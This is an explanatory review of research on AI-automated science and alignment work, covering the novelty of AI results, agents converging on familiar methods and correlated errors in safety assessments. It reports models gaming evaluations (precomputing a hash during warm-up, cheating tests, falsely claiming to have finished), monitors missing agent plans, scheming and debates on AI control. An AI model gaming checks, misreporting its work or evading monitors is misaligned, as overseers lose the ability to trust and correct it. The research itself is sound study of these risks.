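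The results that Kulkarni highlights mostly adapt, combine or check known techniques, and none clearly introduces a new concept. That would put Algorithmist's strength in Boden's first two categories, though most published human work belongs there too.

One of Algorithmist's most useful results was finding a flaw in a published privacy proof from 2020, which it confirmed with a counterexample of only three items. This was new knowledge, but it came from reading a single source closely rather than from combining ideas.

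Kulkarni also concedes that one of the clustering results "may also be derivable" from a 2023 paper, so even with an agent assigned to judge novelty, he could not be sure the result was new. The doubt is partly about what novelty means, because every theorem is derivable from earlier ones. A result adds more the harder it is to derive, and there is no sharp line between one that an expert could read off the 2023 paper in ten minutes and one that would take a year.

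### Three questions about a result

In these cases, it is more useful to ask what the result adds to the model's sources, whether the addition follows from them, and whether anyone had thought of it before. Whether the model recombined its sources does not decide any of the cases.

| Result | What it added | Does it follow? | Did anyone have it before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | A link between two groups of papers | Plausibly; a trial supported it for one form | Apparently not |
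| GPT-5's ten Erdős problems | References | Yes | Yes |
| Erdős problem 281 | A proof | Yes | Apparently not, but two old theorems imply it |
| 3SUM and APSP | A way to skip unneeded multiplications | Yes | Apparently not; specialists had tried |
| Riemann hypothesis | An estimate about primes from a chain of theta lifts | Yes | Apparently not |
| Algorithmist's extra clustering result | A guarantee for more ways of measuring distance | It has a proof, which other agents reviewed | Possibly implied by a 2023 paper |

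The last column can never contain a definite no, since someone may always find a precedent. Even so, all three questions are about as easy to answer in mathematics as in any field, because a theorem has an exact statement, which makes it fairly clear what someone has added and what would count as an earlier version.

Claims in prose are vaguer. The two reports on code comments lead to the conclusion that the monitor will miss the agent's plans. An earlier blog post may have argued that such monitors "can be unreliable", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is the same point. The same idea can also appear under a different name, as it did in the "resonance graph" proposal.

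Outside mathematics, the hardest question is often whether a conclusion follows. The conclusion about the monitor depends on facts that may be missing from both reports, such as whether the developers have since changed the monitor to read comments. Somebody has to run the monitor on the agent's code to check the conclusion, just as DiGiacomo and colleagues had to run a trial.

Claude could discard most of its 650 unsuccessful ideas because they visibly did not lead to a proof. A model that combines findings about AI safety has no comparable way to rule out mistakes, so a wrong combination can look as convincing to the reader as a right one. AI agents that run machine-learning experiments can test some of their own conclusions, but an experiment gives evidence about particular models under particular conditions, and the agents may misread it.

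## How original automated alignment research is

Some alignment failures are fairly easy to measure because researchers have already built benchmarks for them. An AI agent can propose a way to train such a failure out of a model, try it, and soon see whether the scores improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and report experiments with little human direction. They also kept a description of every method the agents proposed, so the study shows how often the agents tried something new as well as how often they succeeded.

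### Ten failures, five agents

The agents worked on one failure at a time, each in a small open model that clearly showed it:

| Failure | Behaviour the benchmarks penalize |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in a disguised form |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage |
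| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

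Each run began with four agents searching the web and writing a shared survey of earlier methods, with instructions for reproducing them. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper with at least five references, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A monitor first checked that the method used no benchmark data and no answers from a stronger model. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code.

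A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score s₀ and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which gives agents a reason not to neglect any of them. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 20% (the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05), while the ordinary average is about 28%. The program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

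The gains extended beyond the benchmarks that the agents had optimized for. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark held out from the agents. The selected methods also did better in almost all the behavioural audits, in which another model generates conversations designed to provoke the failure.

### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 proposals from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per proposal, and the proposals covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best agent method closed more of the gap than the best human method, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do better.

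The conditions were uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Some researchers might have fixed this on a second attempt.

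The human and agent proposals were sometimes very similar. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method had the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally. The agent's version, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", used pairs of prompts that differed only in one planted statement, such as "Australia's capital is Sydney" or "Australia's capital is Canberra". It trained the model to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything it reads. The human proposal included true statements for the same reason, but not in exactly matched pairs. Both cited earlier papers on this kind of training.

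### Convergence on familiar methods

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of those for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. Of those for power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely.

These percentages somewhat understate how inventive the agents were. The five agents working on a failure read the same survey and watched the same leaderboard, so one early success could shape most of what followed. The rules also excluded many alternatives. For example, agents could not copy a stronger model's answers, and the limit of 30 minutes on one GPU made reinforcement learning rare.

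The categories are also broad. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a direction associated with some behaviour. The winning method used steering to make a less sycophantic version of the model, then trained the original to imitate it. Counting by broad approach would group this with a plain repeat of Wei and colleagues' method. The study doesn't give corresponding percentages for the human proposals, so it is unclear whether people under the same rules would have proposed a wider range of approaches.

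A further experiment gives better evidence that the agents tend to converge. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues started some teams with five different human proposals, one per agent. They sorted the methods into eight families and measured diversity as Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. The entropy is 3 bits if all eight families are equally common and zero if every method belongs to one family. Teams with five different proposals started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose agents shared one proposal. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs all teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of eleven methods belong to the same family. The varied starting points did not improve the final scores either.

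The literature review is an obvious possible cause of the agents' similar methods, but the study tested how it affected performance, not whether agents without it chose more varied methods. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, agents with the review closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7%. Agents with both the review and internet access closed only 23.3%, so chance probably explains much of these differences. Agents without the review might have converged on similar methods anyway, since Claude probably learned much of the same literature in training.

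### Two scales of novelty

The study also scored novelty directly, on two scales from 1 to 100. Dissimilarity measures how far a method's core mechanism is from anything published. Surprise measures how unlikely it is that a researcher who knew the literature would think of the method. The two scores can differ. For example, a method that nobody has published because it is too obvious to be worth a paper could score high on dissimilarity but low on surprise.

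On the dissimilarity scale, a score of 21–40 means the method is a close variant of a known technique. A score of 41–60 means it has a substantial component or combination that no single earlier method contains, which is roughly where synthesis would begin. On the surprise scale, 21–40 means an obvious combination, and 41–60 means a sensible but not immediately obvious adaptation.

Three Claude models with web search scored each idea twice. The version of the study that Anthropic (2026) published shows the averages:

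| Group | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human proposals (30) | 45 | 42 |
| Typical agent methods (30) | 37 | 33 |
| Best agent methods (7) | 42 | 36 |

The human proposals scored higher on both scales but were not very novel either. Even experienced researchers with a working day to think mostly adapted known methods. The agents' task was to raise a benchmark score, and a random sample of their attempts probably includes many small variations on whatever was already working. Their typical scores may therefore reflect the task more than their ability.

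Model judges often disagree with experts about novelty, and these judges come from the same family as the agents, which could bias the scores in either direction. A Claude judge might rate a Claude agent's idea as less novel because it would have proposed the same thing, or as more novel because the writing resembles its own. A name such as "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing" can also make a known mechanism harder to recognize, as "resonance graph" did in the proposal on uncertainty.

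### Requiring novelty

To see whether the agents could be more original, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on two failures with a filter. An agent could train a method only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated its surprise above 60. The table compares the winning methods:

| Measure | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
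| Dissimilarity | 47 | 57 | 47 | 69 |
| Gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Behavioural audit | Safer | Barely safer than the untrained model | Less safe | Much safer |

The higher surprise scores were almost guaranteed, because the filter rejected anything that scored lower. The rise in dissimilarity is more informative, since the filter did not select for it. But agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so they may partly have learned to describe their methods in ways that the judge rated as surprising.

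The 11-point gain on sycophancy could easily be luck. In the tests that removed parts of the set-up, on the same failure and model, repeated runs of one condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions. But the filter did not lower the benchmark score on either failure, which suggests that the agents return to familiar methods by default and can find workable alternatives when they have to. The audits are less encouraging, because the more novel method was much better on one failure and worse on the other.

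### Other research agents

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, looked for novelty in working solutions to engineering problems. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as making a program faster or training a better model, and kept each model's best of three attempts at each task, which gave 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories, and the researchers then checked every one it had labelled novel. Only three of the 252 (1.2%) kept the label. In the largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), several established techniques were added to a standard approach.

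Another 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited the evaluation. In a related experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a program that calculates a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. It computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored result during the timed test, so the program only looked faster. A search for unusual solutions will turn up shortcuts like this as well as new ideas, and in the original set of solutions the shortcuts were five times as common.

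The three novel solutions also used familiar components. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture was moving and shifting it accordingly. Video compression has long worked in a similar way, so "novel" here seems to mean new for the task. The count of novel solutions could also be too low, because the researchers did not recheck solutions that Claude had put in other categories. They also did not classify the experts' reference solutions, many of which may combine known techniques too.

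Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents a more open problem. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model only matches its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, but they were tuning four published methods, not inventing new ones.

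Wen and colleagues describe some of the agents' ideas as "alien". Their example, Overlap Density, scored 0.75. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's representations of them, partly by checking whether similar examples have the same label. Comparing an example's label with those of similar examples is a decades-old way of finding mislabelled data, so even this method looks like an unusual combination of known parts.

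The two alignment studies reached different conclusions about whether people can prevent convergence. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents given no directions soon converged on a few approaches, while agents each given a different, loosely worded direction kept to varied approaches and scored higher. Chen and colleagues gave their agents detailed proposals and explicit permission to abandon them, which may be why the variety did not last. They also ran each condition seven times, while Wen and colleagues used one team per condition, so the earlier result is less certain.

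Convergence also appears outside alignment. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers, using embeddings to measure how far apart they were. Within a research area, the AI ideas were on average 7.5% closer to each other than the human papers were. The difference was modest but appeared in 11 of 12 fields. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five papers each agent started from (a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for the human papers). This second comparison is less fair because the human papers only had to cite one of the five, perhaps in passing.

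The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that scoring ideas one at a time cannot detect this kind of narrowing. Each of a hundred similar proposals may be new compared with the literature, and a judge who sees only one cannot know about the other 99.

### When a benchmark decides

If the goal is a model that lies less, it hardly matters whether the training method is new. The agents' familiar methods worked on unseen tests, and each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

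In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two models may differ more in other respects.

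Familiar methods are also easier for people to check, and convergence can be a sign that agents are learning. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began mostly with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, then switched to preference optimization when it scored better. An agent that kept trying unusual methods just for variety would probably have wasted much of its time.

The best objection is that a benchmark only approximates what people care about. On power seeking, the ordinary and novel methods closed the same share of the gap on the benchmark, but the novel one was far safer in the audits. Methods of the same kind may also share a weakness, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

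He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, found a related problem in agents that repeatedly edit training code. The agents kept changing different lines, but over 500 rounds the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%, much as a writer might keep paraphrasing the same few points. By round 300, the agents had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much on the measure they were optimizing as on other tests. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the other tests covered different tasks. But when the researchers steered the agents towards neglected kinds of change and undid edits that helped only the optimized measure, more of the gains carried over to the other tests, with little or no loss of speed.

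### When someone has to choose what to measure

People did much of the original thinking in the study of ten failures when they built and selected the benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Other methods generalized partly because people had picked several benchmarks that tested the same failure in different ways.

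Convergence does more harm at this stage. Suppose every existing sycophancy benchmark tests whether a model gives in to a user's stated opinion. A model could pass them all and still leave bad news out of a summary for someone who obviously wants good news. An agent that surveys the literature and optimizes for the usual benchmarks has no reason to look for this failure, even if it tries thousands of training methods. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, accordingly describes the "true question" as when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively.

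Early attempts suggest that agents still need help with this. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks of research ability. When Muse Spark chose the subject itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100, which left little room to distinguish strong models. When Muse Spark got one sentence of human direction, Opus 5 scored 83.1 and 90.7 on benchmarks about two subjects. When Muse Spark got detailed instructions and a selection of sources, the scores were 65.9 and 84.4. A model's review of the drafts flagged two tasks as textbook bugs that the tested models had probably memorized.

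This evidence about originality is limited because only one run was unaided, on a different subject from the others, and a harder benchmark does not necessarily measure anything new. Li, Jin and colleagues also expect the need for human help to change as models improve.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no benchmark. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of which studied the personas that language models adopt and had authors from the UK AI Security Institute. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

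Originality was not the main problem. The personas paper received 3 out of 4 for it, its highest mark, and the other paper received 2. The agents' first hypotheses were close to those the authors had started with, which could mean the agents followed the same literature or had good judgement about what to try. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same design.

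Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, selecting for more surprising ideas would probably not have fixed either paper, because the agents already had ideas worth testing and gave up on them too early.

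## Independent evidence and repeated evidence in AI safety research

The experts who rejected the two agent-written papers could judge each one separately, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has to weigh many reports together. Even when each report is sound, the developer can overestimate the evidence by counting reports. Ten reports that a model is safe provide only one independent piece of evidence if they all rely on the same experiment, even if each is worded differently.

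### Safety assessments built from AI research

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe this danger in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on aligning their successors. At each step, the research contributes to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that model, which then helps to assess the one after it. The researchers argue that this could end in disaster even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

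Their main reason is that alignment research includes many tasks that lack a clear criterion for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Judging how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a larger one is much harder than checking whether a program runs, and experts can agree on the wrong answer. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Experiments eventually corrected them, but a developer that deploys a dangerous model by mistake may not get the chance to correct the error.

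Some failures occur in individual reports. Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Models from spring 2026 already misreported their work sometimes. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People can catch such cases fairly easily, but an unjustified inference from a test result to a safety claim is harder to catch because it doesn't cause a test to fail.

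Other failures occur when someone combines the reports. Even if each report's uncertainty estimate is accurate, the overall assessment will be overconfident if the person combining them treats their errors as unrelated. Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons why errors are correlated: agents share weights, training data and training methods; human reviewers share biases; and whole research programmes share assumptions and techniques. A visible example is that automated researchers converge on a few familiar methods.

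### What ten reports are worth

The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. Bayes' theorem says how much a report should change the odds that a model is safe:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose a model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each of ten favourable reports is three times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and the probability that it is unsafe falls below 0.002%. If all ten restate one source, they count as one report, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability that the model is unsafe is 25%.

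Most real collections of reports lie somewhere in between. For n reports whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation r, the effective number of studies is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n estimates with independent errors divides the variance by n, but correlated errors allow it to fall only by a factor of n_eff. For ten reports this gives:

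| Correlation r | Effective number of studies | Odds that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | about 320 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 |

Even a low correlation between reports removes most of the apparent certainty. At r = 0.5, further reports hardly help, because the effective number of independent reports cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.

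The formula assumes that all reports are equally precise and that every pair is equally correlated. The last column raises 3 to the power of n_eff, which is exact for normally distributed measurements but only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts. The correlation r must be between the reports' *errors*, since accurate reports will agree because they are right. This makes r hard to estimate in safety research, where people often do not know which reports were wrong.

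### A shared assumption

A single correlation can also hide the worst case. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. But all ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers will come out favourable whatever the new model is like. If the theory is right, each paper independently has a 90% chance of being favourable for a safe model and a 30% chance for an unsafe one. The probability of ten favourable papers is then

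$$0.9 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.41 \text{ if safe}, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.10 \text{ if unsafe}$$

Even odds therefore rise to only about 4 to 1. Another ten favourable papers would lower them to about 2 to 1, because real tests of a safe model should occasionally give bad results, and an unbroken run of good results suggests that the theory has failed.

The effective number of studies would not reveal the problem. If the model is unsafe, the errors of any two papers in this example have a correlation of only 0.19, so the formula gives 3.7 effective studies and odds of nearly 30 to 1.

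In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) proves a general version of this point, that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. When he tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. That is only 17 problems, and wrong answer keys could account for some of them, but the plausible range for the shared failure rate (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction.

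### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so using several does not guarantee independent reports. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Safety research will mostly use the most capable models, so the reports it relies on may be especially likely to share errors.

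*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective numbers to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same accuracy. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

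Panels of people seemed more independent, with ten human labels equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But this comparison favours people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

Agreement is more reliable on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer for none of 530 mathematics problems and only 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. The paper counts four of the six as genuine errors. In one of the four, every model gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. These errors came from a shared convention, and a shared assumption would mislead a group of alignment papers in the same way.

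None of these studies measured errors in alignment research, so 0.39 is not an estimate of r for safety reports. The correlation could be lower for long investigations, where agents make many separate choices. It could also be higher, because fewer results in alignment have a right answer that would lead the models to depart from what they read.

### Similar answers to open questions

Similar ideas can also be a problem when safety researchers choose what to investigate, even if none of the ideas is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. The average similarity of answers from two different models, measured with embeddings, was between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

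These similarity scores exaggerate the effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers and found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, often score highly too because they share a topic, length and style. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither study had a human baseline, so they don't show whether models converge more than people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity.

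Tang and Yang found that AI-generated research ideas were more similar to one another than human papers were. Ideas from different models were slightly less similar than ideas from the same model, but mixing models closed only about a third of the gap with human papers.

### When a model confirms a hypothesis

Suppose a researcher suspects that human raters teach models to be sycophantic, and a model agrees and gives clear reasons. The hypothesis is common in the alignment literature, so the model would probably agree whether or not it were true. If the model would agree 95% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 90% when it is false, its agreement multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by only 1.06. Ten such answers would raise 1-to-1 odds to only 1.7 to 1, even if they were independent.

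The model's answer can still be useful if it leads the researcher to a study with real data, but the evidence is in the study. A researcher who already knew of the study has learned nothing about the hypothesis. A correct prediction of a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff would be better evidence.

An agent that tests someone else's hypothesis in a new experiment still adds evidence, provided that the experiment could have contradicted the hypothesis. This is hard to guarantee when the agent also designs the experiment. If the agent knows the hypothesis from its training data, it may, as people do, choose measurements that tend to support the hypothesis or stop looking for mistakes once the expected result appears.

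A further difficulty in AI safety is that the literature may have influenced the model under study. If a model was trained on hundreds of papers about AI systems resisting shutdown, its claim in an interview that it would resist could be an accurate prediction of its behaviour or a restatement of those papers. Its behaviour in a realistic test is better evidence, though the same papers could have influenced that too.

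### Models as reviewers

A developer might have a second model check the first one's reports. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%.

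Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using probes, small classifiers that infer from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example above, that reduction would lower joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both models' error rates would lower it to 4.2%, so a more accurate reviewer may help more than a less similar one. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Joint acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

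In these tests, the two models judged the same fixed claims. Errors may be more correlated when one model reviews what another has written, especially if both learned from the same papers. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so a model reviewer might reject a correct result that contradicts the literature.

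A reviewer can check for shared errors without an answer key by separately assessing a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models' written answers both accepted were false, and this check could establish that at least 11% were. But it cannot catch models that accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is the kind of error a shared assumption would probably produce.

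A reviewer with different information may therefore help more than one from a different company. A reviewer that can rerun the code or examine the raw transcripts can find errors it would have missed by reading only the finished report.

### Plausible but shallow research

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects AI research to fail in roughly this way. *The case against AI control research* (2025) argues that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", meaning output that looks fine at first glance but does not solve the problem. In his scenario, a developer uses an early, roughly human-level AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a convincing but wrong answer, nobody can safely test it on a real superintelligence, and the developer goes ahead. Wentworth therefore objects to the amount of effort that goes into AI control, which aims to prevent harm from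 early models that deliberately work against their developers.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations but a poor argument for giving it less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks stopping early models from escaping or sabotaging research would reduce risk in many possible futures. Eight months later, Wentworth answered that the two had identified their disagreement but had never argued it out. They disagreed about how likely and how fixable such deliberate deception is. Another commenter put invented numbers on both dangers and concluded that work on each deserves billions of dollars.

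A more direct challenge in the same discussion was that people could test the AI on problems whose answers are easy to check. Wentworth replied that the same AI could make real breakthroughs on those problems and still produce slop in alignment, because when evaluators can't verify an answer, training rewards whatever convinces them.

Later results fit this prediction in part. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, where Lean could check every step, while experts rejected both of the agent-written papers on open-ended AI questions. That is a small sample, and the agents ran on a different model from the one that worked on the proof. In a blind review that *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports, AI research proposals scored 20 points below human papers on expected success but only 4 points below on presentation, which is roughly what slop would look like. (The reviewers thought that 86% of the AI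 proposals were AI-written, compared with 39% of the human papers, so they may have marked some down for that reason.)

However, the experts noticed that the two papers were bad. Slop is most dangerous when reviewers can't recognize it, so visible failures in 2026 do not show that Wentworth's scenario is likely. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski finds the scenario plausible and suggests that it gives capabilities and alignment researchers a shared interest in making AI output less sloppy.

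The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he writes that "we have a real shot" but that there are many ways to fail. He suggests automating empirical alignment research first, because experiments give clearer feedback than conceptual arguments, then using the results to make progress on conceptual questions. A commenter on the essay replied that progress in capabilities ultimately shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while only fallible human judgement can assess alignment.

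Carlsmith's order of work seems sensible, but it helps less with combining evidence, because many well-run experiments on small models can still rest on the same assumption about how small models relate to large ones. Running more of these experiments will not test that assumption.

### Originality, correctness and independence

One objection is that human researchers share sources too. Alignment researchers read many of the same papers, and a popular assumption can spread through a field without AI. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but think automation makes the problem worse, partly because agents can write far more reports than people can review and copies of a single model have more in common than colleagues do. It is unclear how much worse, since nobody seems to have compared how correlated errors are in safety research done by humans and by AI.

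Another objection is that developers often want accurate restatement. Someone assessing a model needs to know which attacks have worked on similar models, and an original answer would probably be false. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new reports, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. That would leave fewer reports to combine, although the new reports could repeat any assumption the originals shared. Accurate summaries of a single study do no harm as long as nobody counts them as separate studies.

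Independent reasoning can also be wrong. If reports are equally likely to be favourable whether a model is safe or unsafe, ten independent reports leave the odds that it is safe unchanged, just as one does.

Originality, correctness and independence can therefore come apart. The table compares four reports that someone might write after reading a study that found a model to be honest:

| Report | Is its conclusion original? | Is it correct? | Is its evidence independent of the study? |
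|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary | No | If the study was | No |
| A replication with new questions and new code | No | Probably, if done well | Mostly |
| A new theory based on the study and other papers | Yes | Possibly | No |
| A new argument from first principles with a mistake in it | Yes | No | Yes |

The replication and the summary would both rank near the bottom on a test for originality. But the replication may well be the most useful of the four to a developer deciding whether to release the model, because unlike the theory and the summary, it could have shown that the model lies.
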